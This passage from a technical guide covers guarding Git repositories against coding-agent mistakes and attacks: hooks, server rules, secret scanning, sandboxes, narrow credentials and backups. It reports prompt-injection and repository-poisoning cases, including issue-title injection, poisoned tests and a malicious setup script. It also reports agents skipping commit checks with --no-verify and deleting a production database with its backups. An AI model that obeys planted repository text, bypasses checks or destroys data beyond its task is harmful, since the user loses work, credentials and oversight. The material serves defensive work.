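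Neither option protects commits that the local repository already knows about. If an agent moves `main` back by five commits and pushes with both options, the remote branch is where Git expects it and the reflog contains the five commits, so Git accepts the push and the commits disappear from the remote branch. The lease helps prevent an agent from overwriting commits a colleague has just pushed, but an agent that rewrites the wrong branch can easily pass the check. It therefore suits the agent's own branches better than `main`.

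If Alice hasn't pushed C yet, the remote is still at A, so the lease succeeds and `main` moves to B. Her commit is safe on her computer, but Git will reject her next push until she reconciles C with the new history.

A wrapper that replaces `--force` with `--force-with-lease` has to remove the original flag as well as add the new one, because `--force` turns off the lease check when both are present. It also has to remove any plus sign before the branch name, as in `+main`.

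### Git's own hooks

Git runs its own hooks no matter which program called it. Git's hooks manual lists more than twenty, and four of them are particularly useful for checking an agent's work:

| Hook | When it runs | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pre-commit` | Before Git obtains the commit message | The index, which the script reads itself | The commit |
| `commit-msg` | Once the message is ready, before the commit exists | The file that holds the message | The commit or merge |
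| `pre-push` | Before Git uploads anything | The remote, and the old and new commit for each branch | The whole push |
| `reference-transaction` | When a Git command creates, moves or deletes a branch or tag | The name, with its old and new commit | The change to the branch or tag |

The pre-commit hook is a good place for a password scan because it runs after staging. If the model requests `git add . && git commit -m "Fix parser"`, an agent hook runs before either command, when the new files are not yet in the index. The pre-commit hook runs after `git add`, so it can scan exactly what Git is about to record.

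A commit-msg hook checks only the commit message. A team could use it to require a ticket number or to reject a message that contains an access token copied in by the model. The hook can also edit the message.

The pre-push hook can recognise a force push without reading the command. For each branch, Git gives it a line such as this one, with the hashes shortened:

```text
refs/heads/main 67890 refs/heads/main 12345
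```

Here 67890 is the local commit and 12345 is the remote's current one. The script can use Git to check whether 12345 is an ancestor of 67890. If it isn't, the push would remove commits from the branch. This check doesn't depend on how the command is written, so it catches `git push origin +main`, `git -C ../site push --force` and the push inside `npm run release`, all of which the agent hook in the previous section missed.

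The reference-transaction hook covers the most commands. According to Git's *refs* commit, which introduced the hook, its original purpose was to keep several copies of a repository in sync, which was difficult because many Git commands had no hook. For example, it can stop `git branch -D export-draft` or prevent any command from moving the local `main` backwards.

The hook can't save uncommitted edits from `git reset --hard`, because Git replaces the files before it moves the branch, and the edits are gone before the hook can block the command. It also runs too late to stop a push from the local side, because Git updates its local record only after the remote has accepted the new commits.

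Git calls this hook several times for one change and tells it which phase the change is in. Until 2026, a script could stop the change only in the "prepared" phase, when Git has locked the branches but not yet moved them. In March 2026, a patch described in *refs* (Ju, 2026) added an earlier phase, "preparing", in which the script can stop the change before Git locks the branches. According to a warning in the patch, older scripts that return an error for any phase they don't know will now block every branch update.

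If one of these scripts crashes, the operation stops, except in the later phases of the reference-transaction hook. But Git ignores a hook file that isn't marked as executable, so if someone copies the script without that marking, the commit goes ahead unchecked.

A local hook is also easy to lose. By default, Git looks for hooks in `.git/hooks`, which is not part of any commit, so a fresh clone doesn't include them. Git 2.54, released in April 2026, makes this easier to manage, according to GitHub's *Highlights from Git 2.54* (2026). A user can now define hooks in a configuration file:

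```ini
[hook "no-leaks"]
   event = pre-commit
   command = ~/bin/leak-detector
```

In the user's `~/.gitconfig`, this entry applies to every repository on the computer, including one that an agent has just cloned. Several hooks can share an event, so a team can add a password scanner without changing its formatting check. Collabora's *Git hooks upgraded* shows the same arrangement before a push, with separate entries for a code checker and a leak detector. `git hook list pre-commit` shows which hooks Git will run before a commit and where each one is defined. The list is worth checking in each project because a repository's own configuration can turn off a hook defined in `~/.gitconfig`.

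Git hooks especially matter for Aider, which has no documented hook of its own for proposed actions. The documentation for *destructive_command_guard 0.4.5*, a tool that blocks destructive commands, lists an agent hook for Claude Code but only limited support for Aider, through Git hooks.

The `--no-verify` option makes Git skip the pre-commit and commit-msg hooks during a commit, and the pre-push hook during a push. Aider uses it for commits by default, and developers have reported other agents skipping local commit checks. A check that matters therefore has to run again on the server, where `--no-verify` has no effect.

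### Rules on the server

A Git server can run two hooks before it accepts a push. The pre-receive hook runs once for the whole push, and the update hook runs once for each branch. Both receive the branch's name, current commit and proposed new commit.

Suppose an agent pushes two branches at once, an ordinary update to `parser-fix` and a forced one to `main`. If the pre-receive hook rejects the push, the server accepts neither update, but if the update hook rejects only `main`, the server can still accept `parser-fix`. In either case, Git sends the hook's message back to the agent's computer, so the model can read why the push failed.

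Git's manual suggests using the update hook to forbid forced changes, with the same ancestor test that a pre-push hook can run. The server can also block all such pushes without a script, through the setting `receive.denyNonFastForwards`, and `receive.denyDeletes` blocks branch deletions. No option on the agent's side can override either setting. They also block a force push with a lease, because it has the same result on the branch.

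Running these scripts requires control of the server. GitHub has traditionally offered custom pre-receive hooks only in Enterprise Server, the edition that companies run themselves. On its hosted service, teams choose from ready-made rules instead:

| Rule | Availability on GitHub's hosted service |
|---|---|
| Custom pre-receive or update script | No |
| Protected branch, including required reviews and tests | Public repositories on all plans; private ones on Pro, Team and Enterprise Cloud |
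| List of who may push to a branch | Organisations only: public repositories on the free plan, all repositories on Team and Enterprise Cloud |
| Secret scanning at push | Free for public repositories; others need GitHub Secret Protection |

A protected branch is a branch that a repository's administrators have placed under server rules. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, each rule blocks force pushes and branch deletion by default. A rule can cover a single branch or all branches that match a pattern, such as those with "release" in their names.

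The rules don't apply to the repository's administrators by default. A local coding agent usually pushes with its user's login, so it shares any exemption the user has. A programmer who works alone is normally the repository's administrator, so their agent can force-push to the protected `main`. The setting "Do not allow bypassing the above settings" removes the exemption.

Administrators can also require reviews, so that collaborators can't push to the branch directly and must use a pull request that enough people have approved. If an agent adds a commit after the approval, the reviewers may never see it. One GitHub setting cancels the approval when the proposed changes differ from what the reviewers saw. Another requires someone other than the last person who pushed to approve the latest version. The first setting is safer, and GitHub recommends it to teams that worry about unapproved content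 in an approved pull request.

Required tests, which GitHub calls status checks, must report a result of "successful", "skipped" or "neutral" before anyone can merge the change. A merge may therefore go ahead even if a test job never ran. Anyone with write access can report a result. To ensure results come from the real test system, an administrator can name the one app whose reports GitHub will accept.

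Server rules check a change by its effect on the remote branch, so they need no list of dangerous commands. They are slower than a local check and protect less, because refusing a push does not undo changes on the agent's computer, such as a bad commit or a deleted file.

### Secret scanning at push

GitHub's push protection scans incoming commits for passwords and keys and blocks a push that contains one. It has been free for all public repositories since 2023. The repository-level setting is off until an administrator or someone in a similar role enables it, according to GitHub's *What is push protection?*. A separate setting on each user's account is on by default and covers that user's pushes to public repositories.

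The scanner can detect more types of secret than it blocks. It blocks only those that rarely cause false alarms, according to GitHub's *Push protection is generally available and free for all public repositories* (2023). This keeps developers from learning to ignore it, but a plain-word password such as `bluebird7` can still get through. *Push protection*, a reference file for coding assistants, adds that older token formats may also get through. Teams can define their own patterns and turn on blocking for them.

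Coverage also depends on how the agent sends the change. According to GitHub's *About push protection*, the feature covers pushes from the command line and commits made on the website. An agent can use the GitHub MCP server instead of `git push`, but push protection covers that route only for public repositories.

After GitHub refuses a push, the password is still in the local history. The agent may try deleting it in a new commit, but the next push would upload both commits, and GitHub would refuse it again. The agent has to amend or rebase the commit that introduced the password. Since the remote never accepted that commit, this doesn't require a force push.

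### Three commands compared

A force push, a commit containing a password and `git clean` differ in how many of these checks can stop them. `git clean -fd` deletes untracked files without creating a commit or moving a branch, so no Git hook runs. The server can't help either, because it never received the files and Git doesn't contact it during the deletion. Only the agent hook and the wrapper can prevent the loss, by refusing the command or copying the files first.

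| Action | Agent hook | Wrapper | Git hook | Server rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force push to `main` | Before the call, if the command's text shows it | Before Git starts, including in most scripts | `pre-push`, unless `--no-verify` skips it | Protected branch, unless the user is an exempt administrator |
| Commit containing a password | Before `git commit`, if an earlier call staged the file | Before Git starts, though `git commit -a` stages more files afterwards | `pre-commit`, or later `pre-push`, unless `--no-verify` skips them | Push protection, for recognised formats, when the agent pushes |
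| `git clean -fd` | Before the call, if the command's text shows it | Before Git starts, including in most scripts | None | None, because untracked files exist only on the local computer |

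## Can a repository turn the agent, or its hooks, against the user?

A coding agent reads a project's files and runs its code, so whoever controls those files can use the agent too. In repository poisoning, an attacker places text or code in a repository so that an agent working there acts against its user. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's computer. The user only has to clone the project, or update an existing clone, and ask the agent to work on it.

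A repository can harm the user in two ways. Its text can lead the model to request a harmful tool call, or harmful code in it can run when the agent carries out an ordinary command.

| | Text that persuades the model | Code that runs during ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Where it may be | A README, an issue, an error message | An install script, a build file, a test |
| What the attack needs | The model follows the text | The agent installs, builds or tests the project |
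| What an agent hook receives | The harmful command | Only something like `npm test` |

A hook that checks commands can therefore help against the first route but often misses the second. Some attacks combine the two.

### Instructions from strangers

On most public repositories, anyone can open an issue. The developers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, had Claude Code sort new issues automatically. *Clinejection* (Willison, 2026), which summarises an account by the security researcher Adnan Khan, reports that the prompt included the issue's title and that Claude Code was allowed to run shell commands and write files. A stranger could therefore put instructions in a title and have the agent run commands. Khan described how an attack that began this way could compromise Cline's production releases.

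In *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK (2026) reported a flaw in the Claude Code workflow for GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs. An attacker could have used the flaw to compromise any repository that used the workflow, including Anthropic's own. Attackers were already exploiting variants of related configuration mistakes before the article appeared.

An agent that sorts issues needs to read text from strangers, but it doesn't need a shell. Taking the shell away is safer than telling the model to ignore instructions in issues. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) cites a study of 314 injected texts in which up to 84% made GitHub Copilot or Cursor run malicious commands. Even as a maximum, that rate is far too high for a written instruction to be the only protection.

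### How the user's choices change the risk

While research on poisoning has mostly looked at what the attacker does, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, kept the attack nearly constant and varied what the user does. They took 20 real projects from GitHub, five each in Python, JavaScript, C and Java, and added code that sends a system file to an outside server, which they simulated inside an isolated container so that no real data leaked. In half of the runs, the poisoned file contained this code itself, and in the other half it called a script stored deeper in the project.

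The researchers tested every combination of four tasks, four wordings of the request and three sets of extra user instructions, 48 in all. Each combination ran on all 20 projects with both versions of the attack, for 1,920 runs. The main test used Codex with GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, without approval prompts.

An attack succeeded if the server received the file. A language model also read each transcript and judged whether the agent had warned the user about the suspicious code. In a sample of 192 transcripts, the model and the human reviewers each found 20 warnings, but they disagreed on six transcripts.

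| Task | Attack succeeded | Agent gave a warning | Task completed without a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install and run the project | 24.9% | 34.9% | 50.0% |
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% | 34.9% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% | 44.7% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% | 36.7% |

The user's request affected the attack success rate most. Attacks succeeded about five times as often when the user asked the agent to run tests as when the user asked it to fix a bug. The paper reports a 4.5-fold difference, but its rates give 5.3. The poisoned file was a test file in both cases, so its location doesn't explain the gap. A more likely reason is that an agent asked to run the tests will usually run all of them, while an agent fixing a bug may run only a few. The comparison with installation is less direct because the researchers poisoned a build file for that task.

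The agent also gave far fewer warnings during test runs than during installation. While setting up the JavaScript project axios, it noticed a suspicious install script and warned the user before running it. When asked to run the tests in the same project, it read the poisoned file, treated it as part of the test setup and kept fixing and rerunning tests.

In the test runs without extra instructions, 71 of 159 attacks succeeded. The paper's figures imply that the agent hadn't read the poisoned file in about 12 of those. Better judgement in the model would not have helped in those cases, because it had no chance to see the code.

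The wording of the request had a much smaller effect. Attacks succeeded in 25.8% of runs with a plain request, 21.1% with a vague and chatty one, 20.5% with a very short one and 26.5% with one full of typos. Only the short request differed significantly from the plain one, and only barely (p = 0.036). Zhu and colleagues chose these three styles from 15 because the three had differed most from the plain request in a trial on part of the same benchmark. Choosing them this way tends to exaggerate the differences.

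The paper offers two explanations for the results with short requests. The agent may explore the project more thoroughly and discover the poisoned file, or it may do less work and never reach it. The second explanation fits the data better. In one project, the agent made 37 tool calls after a short request and 52 after a plain one, and across the benchmark it gave slightly fewer warnings after short requests. Shorter prompts are not a useful defence, because the agent also completed fewer tasks, and the share of runs that were both successful and safe was about the same.

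Extra instructions made little difference to the overall success rate:

| Instructions supplied | Attack succeeded | Agent gave a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% | 10.5% |
| Ordinary skills, which are files that tell the agent how to do certain work | 25.5% | 10.1% |
| The same skills plus security rules | 22.3% | 14.8% |

The security rules, which told the agent not to run unverified code, for example, seem to have helped mainly during installation. Averaged over the four wordings, attacks on installation succeeded in 26.3% of runs with skills alone and 18.8% with the security rules added. For bug fixes, the rate rose from 9.6% to 11.9%. Each average covers about 160 runs, so some of the change may be chance. Zhu and colleagues point out that a warning often comes after the code has already run.

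They also ran the trials without extra instructions on other combinations of harness and model. Attacks succeeded in 23.0% of runs with GPT-5.5 in Codex, 7.7% with GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, and 6.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Running the tests was the riskiest task in every combination, though only narrowly in OpenCode.

Claude Code's low attack rate is hard to interpret because the paper also reports that the agent completed none of the tasks in those runs. Either the agent often stopped early, which would also prevent attacks, or the check for completed tasks didn't work. The paper also gives two completion rates for the same Codex runs, 64.3% and 36.8%, which also suggests a problem with the check. The attack rates don't depend on this check, but any claim that one agent is safer and equally useful does.

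Approval prompts might have prevented some of these attacks, but probably not many of the ones that happened during test runs, because the user would often have seen a request to run the project's tests, which they had asked for.

### A demonstration with an ordinary setup

In June 2026, Mozilla's AI security team 0DIN showed how the two routes can work together. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a project with normal-looking setup notes. A developer asked Claude Code to get it running. The agent installed the required packages and tried to use the program, but got an error message with instructions to initialise the project first. The agent then ran the command given in the message.

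The command started a setup script in the project. The script fetched a value from the internet and ran it as a command, which gave the attacker a shell on the developer's computer. The attacker could then use everything the developer's account could reach, including access tokens and cloud keys.

The instructions in this attack looked ordinary. Many real programs need initialising, and a competent programmer might well have run the same command. The script fetched the harmful command only while running, so the agent never saw it. An agent hook would have received the initialisation command but no information about the download.

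The developer had little to go on once the script started. The terminal showed only two lines, a notice that initialisation had begun and another that the environment was ready. The best chance to notice something was earlier, by reading the setup script. A careful reviewer or a scanner could flag any script that runs text it has just downloaded. Legitimate installers sometimes do this too, so a flag would call for a closer look and not prove an attack. Hall and Engelbrecht go too far when they write that no scanner would catch the attack because the harmful command was not in the repository, since the setup script was there to be flagged.

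Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show what a setup command will run, including the scripts it starts and anything those scripts download. They advise developers to treat setup instructions in an unfamiliar project as untrusted code. Their article describes a single demonstration, which shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work. Users can also run the first setup of an unknown project in a container without credentials.

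### Hooks that come with the project

A hook is a program that runs with the user's permissions. The script in an earlier section that blocks force pushes could be written to delete files or send a password somewhere instead, and the harness would run it without input from the model. An attacker who can add a hook to a project therefore only needs to persuade the user who opens the project.

Git avoids much of this problem because a clone doesn't include `.git/hooks`, so a stranger's Git hooks don't run on the user's machine. Claude Code, by contrast, reads hooks from `.claude/settings.json`, an ordinary project file, so that everyone on a team gets the same checks.

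The security company Check Point examined this arrangement. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, disclosed three flaws in how Claude Code handled settings supplied by a project:

| Project setting | What it exposed | Anthropic's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Hooks | Shell commands could run at the start of a session, after a general question about trusting the folder but without their own approval | A clearer warning when the user opens the project, August 2025 |
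| MCP servers | A project could approve its own servers, and their startup commands ran before the user answered the trust question | No server starts before the user approves it, September 2025 |
| Address of Anthropic's service | Claude Code could send the user's API key to another server before the user answered | No requests before the user accepts, December 2025 |

Anthropic had fixed all three before Check Point published them in February 2026, so a current version is not exposed. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* gives the first two a severity score of 8.7 out of 10 and the third 5.3. The third could still be serious for a team. Donenfeld and Vanunu found that a stolen key could give access to files colleagues had stored in a shared workspace.

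The fixes for the second and third flaws make Claude Code wait for the user's answer. The fix for hooks is weaker because it relies on the user to read and understand a warning. The old dialog said Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", which suggested another prompt would follow. The new dialog describes the risk better, but a user who wants to start work may still click through it.

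Donenfeld and Vanunu advise looking at folders such as `.claude/` and `.vscode/` before opening a project, and reviewing changes to settings as carefully as changes to code. For an existing clone, the user can run `git fetch` and then this command before merging:

```bash
git diff HEAD...origin/main -- .claude .codex .mcp.json
```

It shows what the remote's `main` would change in these settings. It doesn't show changes to a hook script stored elsewhere in the project, so the user also has to check which files the settings refer to.

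### Trusting one version of a hook

Codex runs a project's hooks only after the user has trusted the project's `.codex/` settings and then reviewed each hook. According to OpenAI, Codex stores the user's approval of each hook with a hash of the hook's definition. If the definition changes, the hash no longer matches, and Codex skips the hook until the user reviews it again. Plugin hooks need the same review, even after the user has installed the plugin.

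Suppose a project has a trusted hook that checks formatting, and an attacker changes it to send files to a server. When the user pulls the change and starts Codex, it warns that a hook needs review. The changed hook doesn't run. The user can open the list of hooks with `/hooks`, see the changed command and leave it off.

This has a drawback for hooks that protect the repository. An attacker could disable a project's force-push hook by changing its definition, and the check wouldn't run until the user reviewed it. Skipping an unknown program is still safer than running it, but the user shouldn't ignore the warning.

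The hash may also cover less than users expect. OpenAI says users trust the "exact hook definition", but a definition often contains only a command that names a script, such as `python3 .codex/hooks/policy.py`. If the hash covers only that text, someone could change the script without triggering a new review. Keeping the script outside the repository, in a folder that project updates don't change, reduces this risk.

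Codex also has a flag, `--dangerously-bypass-hook-trust`, that runs enabled hooks without requiring stored trust. OpenAI intends it for automated jobs whose hooks have already been checked some other way. Using it in a job that builds pull requests from strangers would remove the protection where it is most needed.

### Managed hooks

A company can avoid relying on each developer's review by supplying the hooks itself. In Codex, administrators can define managed hooks, which Codex trusts automatically and users can't disable from the hook list. Administrators can also force the hook feature on, so managed hooks still apply if a developer has turned the feature off locally. The setting `allow_managed_hooks_only` makes Codex ignore hooks from users, projects, sessions and plugins.

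Codex doesn't deliver the scripts that managed hooks run, so the company has to install and update them on every machine. If an administrator distributes the settings but forgets the script, the policy points to a missing file.

Claude Code has a similar setting, `allowManagedHooksOnly`. PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml* says it blocks user and project hooks and most plugin hooks. Hooks still load if they come from plugins the administrator has forced on or are set by programs that use Claude Code's developer kit. According to Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence*, managed settings take precedence over all others, including the command line and the project's files. On the Team and Enterprise plans, an organisation's owners can set them centrally, and Anthropic says Claude Code fetches them when a user signs in.

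In either tool, the managed-only setting also turns off useful project hooks. The force-push hook from the earlier section is in the project's `.claude/settings.json`, so it would stop running. An administrator should move such hooks into the managed settings before turning the option on.

Administrators can also limit where Claude Code's HTTP hooks send data. These hooks pass on details of the agent's tool calls, which may include secrets in commands. The unofficial documentation by brewpirate describes `allowedHttpHookUrls`, a list of permitted addresses. An empty list blocks every HTTP hook, but if no list is set, hooks can send data to any address. A second list limits which environment variables a hook can put in its request headers, where access tokens usually go.

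These lists apply only to HTTP hooks, so a shell-command hook can still use `curl` to send data to any address the computer can reach. The lists also merge across settings sources, according to brewpirate. If those sources include a project's own settings, a hostile project could add its address to the list. Allowing only managed hooks closes both gaps for project hooks, so it's the more important setting.

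A programmer who works alone has no administrator, but can keep protective hooks in their personal settings instead of the project's. A change to the repository then can't alter the hooks, provided the scripts they run are also stored outside the project.

### Hooks that can approve an action

Some hooks can approve an action in place of the user, such as PermissionRequest hooks in Codex and PreToolUse hooks in Claude Code. A mistake in such a hook is more dangerous than a mistake in one that can only deny. Suppose a team tires of approving test runs and writes a hook that approves every command beginning with `npm test`. The agent then requests this:

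```bash
npm test && git push --force origin main
```

The command begins with `npm test`, so the hook approves all of it. If a hook meant to deny force pushes had failed to block the same command, the ordinary approval prompt would still have appeared. A faulty deny hook can also block harmless commands, which wastes time but leaves the other checks in place.

The risk is particularly high with Codex's PermissionRequest hooks, because they control whether commands that the sandbox would otherwise hold back can run. In a poisoned project, a hostile hook could approve any command that the project's text leads the model to request, and the user would see no prompt for the hook or the command.

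A reviewer can't always tell from the settings alone whether a hook can approve an action. The same PreToolUse entry in Claude Code can start a script that only denies or one that also returns `allow`, so the reviewer has to read the script. Even a hook that never approves an action runs with the user's rights, so the reviewer also has to check what else it does.

A safer approving hook compares the whole command with a short list of exact commands and returns no decision for anything else, which leaves the choice to the user. It would not have approved the combined command above, but it would still approve `npm test` when a test file is poisoned, because that command is on the list.

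## What do sandboxes, limited credentials and backups do that a hook cannot?

An agent hook receives the text of a command, but the damage depends on what the program does when it runs. Suppose an agent wants to update a project's test report and requests `./make-report.sh`. The script starts by emptying the folder for old reports:

```bash
cd $OUTPUT_DIR
rm -rf ./*
```

This works if `OUTPUT_DIR` holds the folder's path. If the variable is unset, the first line becomes plain `cd`, which moves to the user's home directory, and the second line deletes every visible file and folder there. The hook received only the script's name, which gives no hint of a deletion. A more thorough hook could open the script and find the `rm`, but it would also need the variable's value to determine what the command would delete. A script also deleted the 48,218 files lost in September. Vendors, including OpenAI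 for Codex, describe hooks as a guardrail and not a complete boundary.

A sandbox instead limits what a program can do. A program must go through the operating system to delete a file, and the operating system checks the request against the limits on that process. Any programs it starts have the same limits. If the agent may write only to `~/my-project`, the script can't delete anything in `~/Documents`, whatever language it is written in. But `rm` continues after an error, so it still deletes the files in `~/my-project` when it reaches them.

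Ji and colleagues recommend limits of this kind because a last line of defence should not depend on the agent's cooperation. They also suggest that the operating system could intercept recursive deletions and ask for confirmation, but they did not build or test this.

### Sandbox modes and approval policies in Codex

Codex has two separate settings. The sandbox mode fixes what a command can do, and the approval policy fixes when Codex has to ask the user. The table shows how some common combinations should affect three actions, according to the limits that OpenAI documents:

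| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | Edit a project file | `git commit` | `git push` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read-only` | `on-request` | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| `workspace-write` | `on-request` | Runs | Asks | Asks |
| `workspace-write` | `never` | Runs | Fails | Fails |
| `danger-full-access` | `never` | Runs | Runs | Runs |

The second row is the default for a project under version control. The third row is safer than `never` sounds, because the sandbox stays in place even though Codex stops asking for approval. The last row removes both the approval prompts and the sandbox. Under a stricter policy, `untrusted`, Codex runs only commands it knows to be safe reads without asking, and asks about the rest.

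In `workspace-write` mode, the read-only protection of `.git` also covers the project's Git hooks, as OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains. Codex protects its own settings folder, `.codex`, in the same way. In the example above, `rm` would delete the project's files but leave its history, so the user could restore everything up to the last commit.

On macOS, Codex uses Seatbelt, the built-in sandbox. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap, which gives a command its own view of the disk with some folders read-only, and seccomp, which restricts the requests a program can make to the operating system. Codex also has a sandbox for native Windows. If the operating system can't enforce the chosen limits, Codex won't run the command, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*.

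The same document describes permission profiles, which are meant to replace the older sandbox settings and were still in beta in July 2026. With a profile, the user can set limits for individual files and folders:

```toml
default_permissions = "careful-edit"

[permissions.careful-edit]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.careful-edit.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
".env" = "deny"
"originals" = "read"
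```

This profile starts from the normal limits for editing a project and also stops commands from reading the password file `.env` and from changing or deleting anything in `originals`. Unlike a line in `AGENTS.md`, it applies even to a faulty script. Codex ignores the profile if an older sandbox setting is still active, so the user should remove that setting first.

### How Claude Code's sandbox differs

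Claude Code uses Seatbelt and bubblewrap too, but its defaults are quite different, according to Anthropic:

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first start | On | Off, until the user runs `/sandbox` |
| Where commands can write | Project and temporary folders | The same |
| What commands can read | Most of the computer | Most of the computer |
| `.git` | Read-only | Writable, except `hooks` and `config` |
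| Network | Off | Only approved domains |
| Native Windows | Supported | Not supported |

If `.git` is writable, Claude Code can commit without leaving the sandbox, but the faulty report script could then delete most of the project's history along with its files.

If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, for example because a Linux package is missing, commands run without it by default. The setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit instead. On native Windows, Claude Code has no sandbox for shell commands. The developer in the September case was probably working there, since the project used Windows junctions.

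Turning the sandbox on can also remove a useful prompt. In Manual mode, Claude Code normally asks before it runs `git clean -fd`. With the sandbox's default setting, auto-allow, it runs sandboxed commands without asking. The sandbox allows `git clean -fd` because the command stays inside the project folder, so it could delete the user's untracked files without a prompt. Deny rules and ask rules for particular commands still apply, so an ask rule for `git clean` brings the prompt back. The user can also keep all the ordinary prompts by choosing "regular permissions" in the sandbox panel.

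When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside the sandbox. The request goes to the user in Manual mode or the classifier in auto mode. An existing allow rule for the command also approves the second attempt, so a rule that seemed harmless inside the sandbox can give the command full access. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` turns these retries off.

### What a sandbox leaves exposed

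Permission to write includes permission to delete, so in both tools a sandbox does not protect uncommitted edits or untracked files in the project unless the user restricts particular paths.

Files an agent writes inside the sandbox can also do harm outside it later. OpenAI gives the example of an altered copy of Prettier, a program that formats code, in the project's `node_modules` folder. If the user's editor runs Prettier on every save, the altered code runs with the user's full permissions. `git status` may not show the change, because projects usually tell Git to ignore that folder.

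Both tools let sandboxed commands read most files on the computer, since compilers and other programs need files outside the project. These often include files with passwords or keys. The network limits make it harder for a command to send those secrets elsewhere, which is why Anthropic says a sandbox needs both file and network limits. A command can still copy a password into a project file, and the user may later commit that file.

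The sandbox also doesn't cover everything an agent can use. In Claude Code, the built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside it. In Codex, MCP servers and connected apps have their own controls. A GitHub MCP server could change a remote branch even while the shell has no network access. Anthropic advises running the whole Claude Code program in Anthropic's sandbox runtime or a container to put all its local processes behind one boundary. That boundary doesn't extend past the network connection, so a GitHub server allowed to connect to GitHub can still change the branch.

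### Worktrees, clones and containers

The simplest way to protect uncommitted edits is to have the agent work in another folder. A Git worktree is a second working tree for the same repository:

```bash
git worktree add -b parser-fix ../agent-tree
```

The agent's edits then don't mix with the user's. The new folder contains only tracked files, which keeps local password files out of it, but the agent may have to install the project's packages again.

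All worktrees of a repository share branches, stashes and one object store, the part of `.git` that holds file contents and commits. If the agent runs `git stash clear` in its own worktree, it also deletes the user's stashes. Claude Code's sandbox allows writes to the shared `.git` directory from a worktree because `git commit` needs them, and protects only the hooks and configuration. Codex keeps the Git directory read-only, even when that directory is outside the worktree's folder.

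A separate clone has its own branches, stashes and object store. When the user clones a repository on the same disk, Git normally saves space with hard links, which are second names for the same data. Deleting a linked file in the clone removes only that name, so the original survives. `--no-hardlinks` makes full copies instead, while `--shared` makes the new clone depend on the original's object store.

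```bash
git clone --no-hardlinks my-project agent-copy
```

In this clone, the remote called `origin` is the user's own folder, not GitHub. The user can therefore fetch the agent's branch, read the changes and push them to GitHub. The clone doesn't include the user's uncommitted edits, so an agent that needs them has to wait until the user commits them.

A container isolates a program from the rest of the computer and gives it access only to the folders the user connects. If the user connects the real project folder with write access, a deletion in the container deletes the real files. A container with its own clone of the repository, like the one Codex uses in the cloud, avoids this.

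In the next table, a script deletes everything it can write to. The agent cannot write to the user's own folder, except in rows where the first column lists the agent as running there.

| Where the agent works | User's uncommitted edits | Local branches and stashes |
|---|---|---|
| User's folder, Codex sandbox | Lost | Safe |
| User's folder, Claude Code sandbox | Lost | Lost |
| Worktree, Codex sandbox | Safe | Safe |
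| Worktree, Claude Code sandbox | Safe | Lost |
| Separate clone, either sandbox | Safe | Safe |
| Container connected to the user's folder | Lost | Lost |
| Container with its own clone | Safe | Safe |

### Credentials that allow less

A network limit that allows `github.com` allows access to every repository on the site. Anthropic warns that allowing such a broad domain can let data leak. The agent's credential determines what it can change on GitHub, and the user's own login may cover dozens of repositories.

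GitHub lets a user limit a fine-grained access token to one repository and to reading only. A deploy key, an SSH key for a single repository, is also read-only unless its creator allows writing. An agent that only needs to download a private library can use either of these read-only credentials, and it cannot push anything with them.

An agent that pushes its own work needs write access to the repository. GitHub's tokens can't be limited to one branch, so branch protection has to set that limit. The token should also lack administrator rights, so the agent can't remove the protection or delete the repository.

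An agent doesn't need an npm or PyPI key to fix a bug. The team can keep publishing keys off the developer's machine and have an automated job publish each release after a person approves it. Both registries also support trusted publishing, which gives the job a short-lived credential so nobody has to store a permanent key. The agent may still be able to edit the file that defines the job, so changes to that file need review too.

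A narrow token helps little if the agent can also read the user's broader one. Claude Code's sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so the user has to name each file and environment variable. It can hide them in two ways. With `deny`, commands can't read the file, and Claude Code removes the variable before the command starts. With `mask`, the command receives a placeholder:

1. The command reads `GH_TOKEN` and gets the placeholder.
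2. It sends a request with the placeholder to `api.github.com`.
3. Claude Code's network proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request.

If the command prints its token or writes it into a commit, only the placeholder leaks. But the agent can still do everything at GitHub that the real token allows. Masking also depends on an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt the traffic. On macOS, Claude Code blocks masked files completely, so tools that log in with them stop working.

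According to OpenAI, Codex in the cloud makes secrets such as database passwords available during setup, when it installs the project's packages, and removes them before the agent starts work. The agent therefore can't leak them, but any test that needs one will fail.

### A copy the agent cannot delete

Backups limit how much an accident can destroy, though they don't prevent it. Suppose a programmer pushes at noon and an agent deletes the whole project folder, including `.git`, at four. If the remote is intact, the programmer loses at most four hours of work, plus anything Git never tracked. Without a remote or another backup, the programmer loses the whole project.

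A backup helps only if the agent can't destroy it too. In the PocketOS accident, the agent deleted the company's production database and its volume-level backups, according to Ji and colleagues. An agent running without a sandbox could also erase a backup drive that is always connected and writable. A Git remote is safer when the branch is protected and the agent's token has no administrator rights.

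Another option is to have a second computer fetch the repository on a schedule. The agent's machine then holds no password for the backup. The second computer should keep dated copies, because a single mirror would also copy a bad force push. Git can pack all branches and tags into one dated file:

```bash
git bundle create project-2026-11-20.bundle --all
```

Remotes and bundles don't contain untracked files, so those still need an ordinary backup. According to TechRadar, some commenters suggested file-recovery software or Windows Shadow Copy, which keeps earlier versions of files, after the September deletion. Recovery software is unreliable once new data has overwritten the old, and Shadow Copy helps only if Windows made a copy before the accident.

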